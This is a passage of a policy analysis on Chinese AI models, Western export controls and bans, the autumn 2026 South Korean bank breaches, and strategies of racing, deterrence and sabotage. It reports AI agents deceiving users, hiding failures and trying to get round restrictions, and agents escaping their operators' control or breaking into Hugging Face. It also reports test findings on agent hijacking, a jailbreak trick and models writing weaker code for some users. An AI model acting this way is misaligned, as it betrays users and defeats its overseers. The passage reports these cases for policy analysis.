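The argument about self-reliance is weaker for chips than for methods. Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had, so it would probably have favoured Huawei even without American controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling them would have helped Chinese labs immediately, with no guarantee that Beijing would stop supporting Huawei.

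Qian also objects that nobody in Washington has said how large a lead would be enough. People she met there wanted tighter controls so that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead, but they could not tell her how far ahead it needed to be. Without an answer, officials can treat each new Chinese model as a reason to tighten the controls again.

The controls may also strengthen the labs' ties to the Chinese state. The higher price of Nvidia chips was one reason DeepSeek raised so much money in October, over a quarter of it from state investors. If Moonshot's foreign suppliers cannot get American licences by February, the company will have to find more computing capacity in China. Alibaba and the state-owned telecoms groups are among the main providers there, and officials favour data centres that use Chinese chips.

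## Limiting Chinese models at home and defending against their misuse

Export controls can slow a Chinese lab's next model, but they do nothing about the models people already use. Since early 2025 Western governments have also been restricting Chinese models at home, in response to three different risks:

- *Data sent to China.* Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends their questions and files to a company that Chinese agencies can order to hand them over.
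- *Bad behaviour in a model run locally.* A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers keeps its data, but the model may still censor answers, write insecure code or obey an attacker's hidden instructions.
- *Attackers with a capable model.* Criminals and spies can use an open-weight model against organisations that have never installed one.

Blocking the app stops the flow of data. Guarding against bad behaviour by a model requires testing it and limiting what it may do unsupervised. The main defence against attackers is better security.

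### What tests have found

The risk to data depends on "who owns and operates" the server, as the China technology expert Samm Sacks argued in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. A bank that uses Alibaba's Qwen through an American cloud company does not have to send anything to Alibaba. DeepSeek's own service is riskier because it stores data in China and collects personal information when users open accounts. Researchers also found critical security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

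In 2025 CAISI, the US testing body, ran the fullest government test of the models' behaviour, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models did.

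CAISI may have a political agenda, but these differences are too large for that to be a likely explanation. The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety training, and its newer models may do better. The differences do not show that anyone in Beijing planted a backdoor, and a model that follows any stranger's hidden instructions is a danger to Chinese users too.

Other testers found that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. This is more worrying because a company that tests a model under only one identity could miss the problem. The developers might have intended the difference, or it might be a side effect of training a model to treat some subjects as forbidden.

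The security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3, a newer model, not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so. In September 2026 Reuters counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. But The Straits Times pointed out that there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies had.

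Congressional investigators also drew on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency that helps defend civilian networks. The advisory is about distillation, which the agencies said six Chinese companies had carried out, probably with their government's knowledge. It therefore deals more with how the companies built their models than with whether the models are safe to use. The agencies also advised American labs to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which could make the Chinese models less safe, because a model trained on altered answers might carry the errors into the products of Western firms that use it.

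Attackers care most about what a model can do without its safeguards. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. American models are therefore more capable of cyberattacks, but their makers can watch for misuse and close accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

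### How far Western firms rely on Chinese models

The two committees questioned three American companies about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in its customer support systems. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb said it mostly used American models and ran the Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

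Price is a large part of the attraction. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a company buys access online, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a column for the legal affairs site Lawfare. The committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a downloaded model on its own machines. The companies also wanted the flexibility to retrain a model on their own data, which open weights allow.

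The most-quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from America went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share of American requests was therefore between 30% and 60%. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that the Chinese share of all tokens on OpenRouter, not just those requested from America, had almost tripled since January to nearly 60%.

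OpenRouter's records leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models themselves, which has the opposite effect. The common claim that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models misquotes the investor Martin Casado. According to the newsletter Memorandum, he estimated that a start-up already using open-weight models had about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones.

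American allies also depend on Chinese models, sometimes without publicizing it. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the government, is based on DeepSeek V3. People discovered this by inspecting its configuration files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

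The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later had to fund a $5bn programme to remove it. The committees argue that models are worse because users can copy, alter and rename them, which makes them harder to find than telecoms equipment. But models are easier to replace. The committees themselves say that replacing one can take months, whereas removing the telecoms equipment took years. If Beijing stops exports, a firm can also keep using weights it has already downloaded, so it depends on China mainly for the next version.

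### Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems

In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order, which the government published in October, also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can apply for exceptions. National security systems come under separate authorities, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

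The ban on DeepSeek's own app changed little, because many agencies had already blocked it in early 2025. The Department of Agriculture recorded one attempt to reach it in the following months, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The rule on other companies' products goes further, because an agency may own software that contains a DeepSeek model without knowing it. But the order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could replace it with Qwen or Kimi, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that those models have also worried security officials. Some of DHS's privacy concerns would also apply to American models.

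Other governments also restricted DeepSeek first. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January 2025 over the handling of personal data, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use within a week or so. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These measures made sense for protecting data, but an Italian company could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own servers.

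The House committees want much broader limits. Among their 12 recommendations, they would:

- ban all Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts;
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water;
- stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

Agencies and contractors could follow these rules only if they knew which models their software contained. The committees' recommendations include a section headed "Know What Is Running". A register of the models inside a product would list each one, the base model it came from and the company running it. With such a register, a buyer of Rakuten's model could have learned of its link to DeepSeek without searching the model's files. Honest suppliers could keep a register fairly cheaply. It would work less well for a model that several developers had altered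 and renamed, and a supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin could leave it out.

Uren called the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warned that the risks are growing and that ordinary tests may miss them, but he replied that this is true of any AI system. His criticism is fair for hidden sabotage, since the published tests found carelessness and bias rather than sabotage. It is less fair for agents, because CAISI had measured how much more easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents.

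DoorDash's precautions are a sensible response to either problem. The company treats all of a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks that nobody has tampered with the model files, though this check cannot reveal a flaw that the developer trained into the model.

A government could help by doing more of the testing itself. CNAS (2026) proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. These assessments would be useful because the American government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Testers can assess a Chinese model without its developer's cooperation once the weights are public.

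### Why a general ban would achieve little

Some American politicians would like to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the private sector too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Outlook India, says a ban might breach the constitutional protection of free speech because the models are freely available online. A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the cases of a Chinese model improved by an American start-up and a version hosted in Europe. Developers have published more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

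A ban on Chinese models could reduce Western firms' dependence on China and their exposure to badly behaved models, because law-abiding companies would delete their copies. It would do almost nothing to stop attackers, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded, and a criminal group could get another from a country without a ban.

Limiting Chinese models could also deprive defenders of a useful tool. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but models hosted by other companies blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems.

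### Paying for a Western alternative

Companies would find it easier to give up Chinese models if they had good substitutes. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab all publish American open-weight models, but Uren judged them worse than the Chinese ones. The House committees propose a national programme that would give qualified developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, with federal agencies as early customers. The committees also want to find a lawful way for developers to train on the outputs of leading American models. Uren liked the plan but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to object strongly to that last part, which would amount to legal distillation.

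The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests a bargain instead. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Congress would grant it only to labs that agreed to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent safety checks. Companies could then plan to use American models, which they cannot do when releases are occasional and voluntary.

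Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter, signed by Nvidia and Dell among others, calling for a strong American ecosystem of open-weight models. All three sell chips, servers or cloud services needed to run them, so they would profit from the policy whatever its merits.

An American alternative would reduce dependence on China without solving the problem of misuse. To win customers from Qwen and Kimi, it would need to be about as capable, and attackers could download it too. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges only a narrow range in which a model is both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish. That range would narrow further if the Chinese models became better at hacking.

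### The breaches at South Korean banks

In late September 2026 an attacker began breaking into South Korean banks with ARTEX, a Chinese open-source hacking tool that searches a system for weaknesses and chooses its next step based on what has already worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. The attacker used Claude partly to help find places to sell the stolen data.

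CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Lim Jong-in of Korea University warned in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that the tool's Chinese origin alone was not enough to show who was behind the attacks. South Korean ministries had been blocking DeepSeek for more than a year and a half by then, which did not protect the banks.

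Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 customers and Yegaram Savings Bank on about 40,000. Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected the intruder and lost nothing, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. The attacker avoided the banks' well-guarded core systems and targeted others, such as sales support platforms. At one bank, the attacker got in through a service that let brokers check the progress of loans.

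Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The weaknesses were ordinary. Firms had failed to install security updates, kept software that its makers no longer supported, or had nobody monitoring their systems at night. Officials also criticised firms for keeping too much customer data.

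Detection was also slow. Shinhan took more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion, Hana Bank almost 42 and KB Kookmin Bank almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. KB Kookmin first counted 119 affected customers and later raised that to 2,210.

Money alone would not have prevented the breaches. KB Kookmin budgeted 86bn won ($64m) for security in 2026, more than twice as much as Shinhan, but expected to spend only 60% of it. Security specialists made up 1% of KB Kookmin's IT staff (17 of 1,673), compared with 5.6% at Woori, which kept the attacker out. Woori was also the only one of the four largest banks whose security chief had blocked or delayed a decision in the previous three years, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). But staffing explains only part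 of the difference, because Shinhan had proportionally more specialists than Woori and still lost the most data of the four.

By early November regulators had received reports of 40 incidents at 37 companies, with more than 473,000 records exposed and at least 1bn won stolen. They announced inspections of all outside connections at about 580 firms. A firm that finds a serious hole must suspend the service until the firm has fixed it, with exceptions for essential services. HeadTopics' *금융위, AI 기반 보안체계 혁신 발표…망분리 규제 전면 해제 추진* reports that firms will also share the addresses and flaws that attackers use, and that the industry's security institute will provide small firms with an AI defence service.

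The most contentious reform would end a 2013 rule that makes financial firms keep their internal networks separate from the internet. Firms complain that the rule prevents them from using advanced AI and cloud services to detect attacks. Regulators plan to phase it out, starting with the best-prepared firms, but security experts fear that this will give attackers new ways in before other protections are ready, according to The Korea Times' *Fighting AI with AI* (2026). A bank could partly avoid this dilemma by running an open-weight model inside its closed network, though many of the best such models are currently Chinese.

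### If the best model stays in China

Most restrictions on Chinese models would be irrelevant if a Chinese lab took the lead and let only the party-state use its best model, because Western companies could not install it and CAISI could not test it. If the lab also sold access online, which MOFCOM's draft rules would allow without a licence, Western governments could block the service to protect data. But their own companies would then lose access to the world's best model, and Chinese intelligence agencies could still use it against Western targets.

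In July 2026, ChinaTalk's guests discussed whether Beijing would copy Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders. If it did, Chinese banks and telecoms companies might get time to repair their systems, but Western ones would be unlikely to be included. Western companies would have to search for flaws with the best American model instead. If that model were only a few months behind the leading Chinese one, it would probably find many of the same flaws, and repairing them would leave fewer for Chinese hackers to use.

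The Chinese model would still find some flaws that the American one missed, and defenders cannot repair a flaw they don't know about. But they can limit what an intruder can reach by isolating minor systems from important ones, deleting data they no longer need and watching their networks day and night. These precautions work whichever model the attacker has, but they take time to put in place. Even after the autumn's breaches, South Korea will not require twice-yearly outside security assessments of smaller financial firms until 2028.

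## Racing ahead, deterrence and sabotage

Better security would limit what a stronger Chinese model could do to Western organisations, but the Chinese lab would still be ahead. Western governments could try to overtake it, threaten to disable it, or attack it. Most writers on these options assume that America leads and worry about how China would respond, so much of their reasoning applies here with the roles reversed. They are also writing about AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work, rather than a somewhat better chatbot.

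### Speeding up Western labs

In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and in July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. To go faster, a government could fund its labs, pool several companies' compute or set up a joint project with its allies.

Pooling computing power might make sense for the United States if it were behind. Most of the world's AI computing power is there, but competing companies divide it among themselves and use much of it to serve customers. A single programme could put more of it into one training run. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, mentions a law that would let the federal government consolidate compute, though he worries that such steps would escalate the rivalry. A joint international project could give the Netherlands, Taiwan and other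 suppliers of the chip industry some say over the result. But Marsh complains that people who propose a Manhattan Project, or a shared laboratory like the European physics centre CERN, rarely explain how governments would set one up or what would happen afterwards.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the advocates' case before disputing it. The case rests on four assumptions:

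- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other country.
- A nation's security therefore depends on who gets there first.
- A rival is racing, or soon will be.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have said that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Advocates of racing ahead add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would delay their work too.

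The second assumption is the most doubtful. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what a country would do with AGI if it built it a year or two before its rival. The rival would know that AGI was possible, and could copy or steal much of the method. The winner could hack the rival's programme, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while the rival caught up. Gwern suspects that governments would put off the drastic choices, much as America did after 1945, when it had no workable plan to remain the only country with the atomic bomb.

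Nuclear weapons are another reason why a lead might not be decisive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the political scientist James Fearon points to North Korea. Its economy is tiny, but the United States cannot safely invade it, because no advantage in tanks or factories removes the risk of nuclear retaliation. AGI would change this only if it allowed an almost perfect first strike or an almost perfect missile defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, because thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance would all have to work, while the other side could add decoys and hide more weapons.

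Fearon's argument should reassure Americans who fear conquest by a Chinese AI leader. It is less reassuring for Taiwan, because he accepts that better targeting could help China early in an attack on the island.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the best reason to think a lead of a few months could matter. If a lab handed all its research to AI systems, it might improve its models so quickly that a rival a few months behind could never catch up. A six-month Chinese lead would be much more dangerous if it included the start of fully automated research.

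The collection's contributors also disagree about whether speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps fears the uncertain period before AGI most, because each side may misjudge the other, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues that racing rewards companies and countries for cutting corners on safety. Brundage's fear seems better founded, because a country in a close race has an obvious reason not to be open. The editors leave this dispute unresolved, but they find broad agreement that traditional arms control suits AGI badly.

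### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to a single choice. Each of two countries decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate and give less attention to the risks. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The model has four quantities:

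- *A* is the value of being first.
- *B* is the value to the country that comes second.
- *x* is the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, through loss of control, misuse or war.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first. A country that accelerates while its rival is careful raises its chance to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which the country has to weigh against *c*.

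Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates against a careful rival then gains 0.25 × (100 − 20), or 20, not counting the harm. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the harm is smaller than that gain and when it is larger.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is careful | 70 | 50 |
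| It is careful, its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, instead of the 60 each they would get by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back, so restraint can last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it then gets 30 instead of 10. The two countries therefore need some way to check on each other.

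Gwern and Fearon in effect doubt that *A* is much larger than *B*. If *A* were only 50, accelerating would gain 7.5, so even a harm of 10 would make restraint stable.

The model also assumes that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one, which is probably wrong. Abraham and colleagues say that changing this assumption would alter their results. Suppose the harm were 10 if one country accelerated and 35 if both did. A country facing a reckless rival would then get 30 by staying careful and 25 by joining in. This matters because the usual argument for a Western crash programme is that China is already racing.

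The two countries also start level in the model, so it does not quite fit a Chinese lead. If China were ahead and a crash programme raised America's chance of coming first from 20% to 30%, the programme would gain America 8, which would not justify causing a harm of 10. But if the Chinese lab were already cutting corners, and a second reckless country added no danger, America would suffer the harm anyway and should still accelerate.

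In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in each round whether to race, until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, provided it can detect the cheating.

Each side's expectations about what the other will do matter in every version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore object that a Western crash programme could bring about the Chinese one it was meant to beat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in October that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

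### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the claim that no great power would let a rival gain complete superiority through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The three expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and hope that the prospect of sabotage would discourage such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could still hit back.

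A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards, while a state following MAIM would disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains mathematically why a trailing country might want to act early. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the other side's arsenal, and *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. Leaving aside the up-front cost, striking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)*D*/π. If *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 100 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 900 when it has one chance in ten. A country that can reliably retaliate can therefore wait safely. The paper assumes that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate at all, so waiting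 would be dangerous. If Fearon is right, that assumption is wrong, because the loser would still have its nuclear weapons.

To deter a Chinese project in this way, Western governments would have to know when it was close to success, be able to hit something it needed, and convince Beijing that they would do it.

Knowing when to act would be difficult. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that nothing in AI development resembles a missile launch, because labs improve their models step by step. A lab might also hide its work in underground or scattered data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the full automation of AI research as a red line, and expect that stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja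 also argue that vague threats can work, since America has never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But if the Chinese lab didn't release its best model, foreign governments would depend on spies, because satellites can show that a data centre is running but not whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments.

Hitting an important target looks easier at present. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that the labs' security is lax and that their chip supply is fragile. Wildeford and Delaney had argued earlier that a lab could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Rebuilding would be especially hard for a Chinese lab because good chips are so scarce in China. Chinese labs also rent data centres abroad, but attacking those would hit a third country, and export controls might cut off the same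 chips peacefully.

Beijing might not believe the threat, because most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this attitude to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. Even then, China has nuclear weapons and might retaliate with them. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China might take a similar view of an attack on its most valuable lab.

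Three RAND researchers objected that even a believable threat might fail, because a country that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it carried on and was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, might avoid the riskiest kinds of research, and would reveal its intentions. This explains how threats could slow a Chinese project, but it gives much less reason to expect that Beijing would surrender a lead it already had.

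### Sabotage and force

Some writers include actual sabotage in their plans because they want time for safety research. In what Marsh calls Plan B, Washington has no agreement with Beijing and tries to build a lead of at least a year, which it uses to make AI safe. It works with cooperative projects and sabotages the others, including Chinese ones. The ability to sabotage might also give China more reason to accept a deal, by worsening its prospects in a race, but it might make Washington less interested in one. Marsh much prefers an agreement, since he thinks sabotage would gain less time and could lead to a third world war.

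MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts the best-known call for force. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His plan was different because many countries would be enforcing an agreement, which is easier to defend than one country attacking another to regain the lead.

If a Chinese lab were ahead, Western governments using sabotage to catch up would find it hard to do enough damage without exposing themselves. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, observes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and the same is surely true of Chinese ones. A government might conceal a smaller operation, but that would probably achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who was responsible.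 But in a crisis with one obvious suspect, Beijing might retaliate without waiting for proof.

Retaliation would also be worse if China led, because its hackers would have the stronger model. Western data centres would be natural targets. Mueller warns that China might attack them even without provocation, since a country that reached AGI first might want to stop others from getting it.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, they think leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race would also raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might launch its own weapons early.

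Even a successful attack might not remove the Chinese lead. A strike on a data centre destroys chips, but the lab could keep copies of its model elsewhere, and its engineers would still know how they had trained it. If the lab had published the weights, thousands of people would have them. An attack would do the most damage to a model still in training, or to a lab that needed all its chips to automate its research. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a model's weights should also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. A trailing country would gain more from a stolen copy than from destroying a data centre.

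Several RAND researchers would rather make Western countries harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack instead of joining an all-out race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. A July 2026 RAND publication argues that countries that don't reach advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the disruption it causes.

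Mueller considers most measures of this kind unthreatening. Hendrycks and Khoja are more wary, because a heavily protected AI project could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. That concern applies more to a leader than to a country trying to catch up. Resilience also suits a trailing West because it would still be useful if estimates of China's lead turned out to be wrong.

### How a closer tie to the state changes these options

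If Chinese labs remain competing companies, a Western Manhattan Project for AI could give Beijing a reason to combine them. If Beijing had already combined them into a national project, Western governments would have less to lose by pooling their own labs, but racing would still carry safety risks.

A threat can work only if it reaches someone who can stop the project. Beijing can already halt work at any Chinese lab, but it may not know what the lab is doing. The CAC, for example, apparently did not know of the alleged data leaks at DeepSeek and Moonshot until Anthropic reported them. If Washington warned Beijing about secret automated research at a private lab, officials might think the warning was a pretext, or need weeks to check it. If the lab were state-run, the officials who received the warning would know about the research and could stop it, but they might be less willing to because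 they would have planned China's defence around it.

In late 2026 China's leading AI labs were still separate businesses, although Mueller describes the country's AI industry as "more centrally controlled" than America's. A Western government that threatened Beijing as if it ran all the labs would be assuming more control than the evidence supports.

A lab's tie to the Chinese state also affects whether it is a legitimate target. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and scientists become lawful targets in war if their AI supports the fighting. The case for targeting a state-run lab that built systems for the PLA would be stronger than the case for targeting a company whose published models the PLA had only downloaded. Neither case would be strong in peacetime, because merely preventive war is usually illegal, as Mueller notes.

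Beijing would treat a missile strike on an AI lab in Hangzhou as an attack on China, whoever owned the lab. State control would matter more after covert sabotage. If the victim were a private company, Chinese leaders could call the damage a crime or an accident and avoid a confrontation. That would be much harder if the state owned the lab and the armed forces relied on its model.

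## Negotiating with Beijing and dealing with the companies directly

Racing and sabotage are both attempts to undo a Chinese lead. Western governments could instead accept the lead for now and negotiate over what each country does with its strongest models. Western labs and researchers could also deal directly with the Chinese companies, whether or not the governments reach an agreement.

### What an agreement could cover

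Proposals for an agreement with China range from a telephone line to a joint halt in development:

- *Incident warnings.* Each government alerts the other to a serious accident or attack involving AI, such as an agent that escapes its operators' control and breaks into foreign networks.
- *Human control of weapons.* Both promise that people will make certain military decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons.
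- *Limits on dangerous capabilities.* Both stop their labs from building or publishing models that can, for example, attack a power grid without human help.
- *A mutual slowdown.* Both cap the compute that labs may use for training, or pause development at an agreed level.

Beijing could agree to incident warnings and promises about weapons while giving up little, because they would leave a Chinese lead intact. In a slowdown, the leading country would have to give up the most, and neither side could safely rely on the agreement without thorough checks.

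### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included this point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

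The next written commitments came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the same commitments. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The agreed wording does not define an incident or give a deadline for reporting one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the United States wanted notices of national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

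The dialogue began as part of the trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but may also tie it to a tariff truce that expires on January 10th 2027.

The results of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on November 19th are much less certain. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention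 weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the military agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Bessent's account is plausible, because Xi had already accepted the nuclear version in 2024. But Beijing has not publicly committed itself to the broader promise and could easily deny having made it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. A commander might comply with the understanding by spending only two seconds approving a list of targets.

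Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulations (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026), but he gave no details. On November 10th Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of any such exchange.

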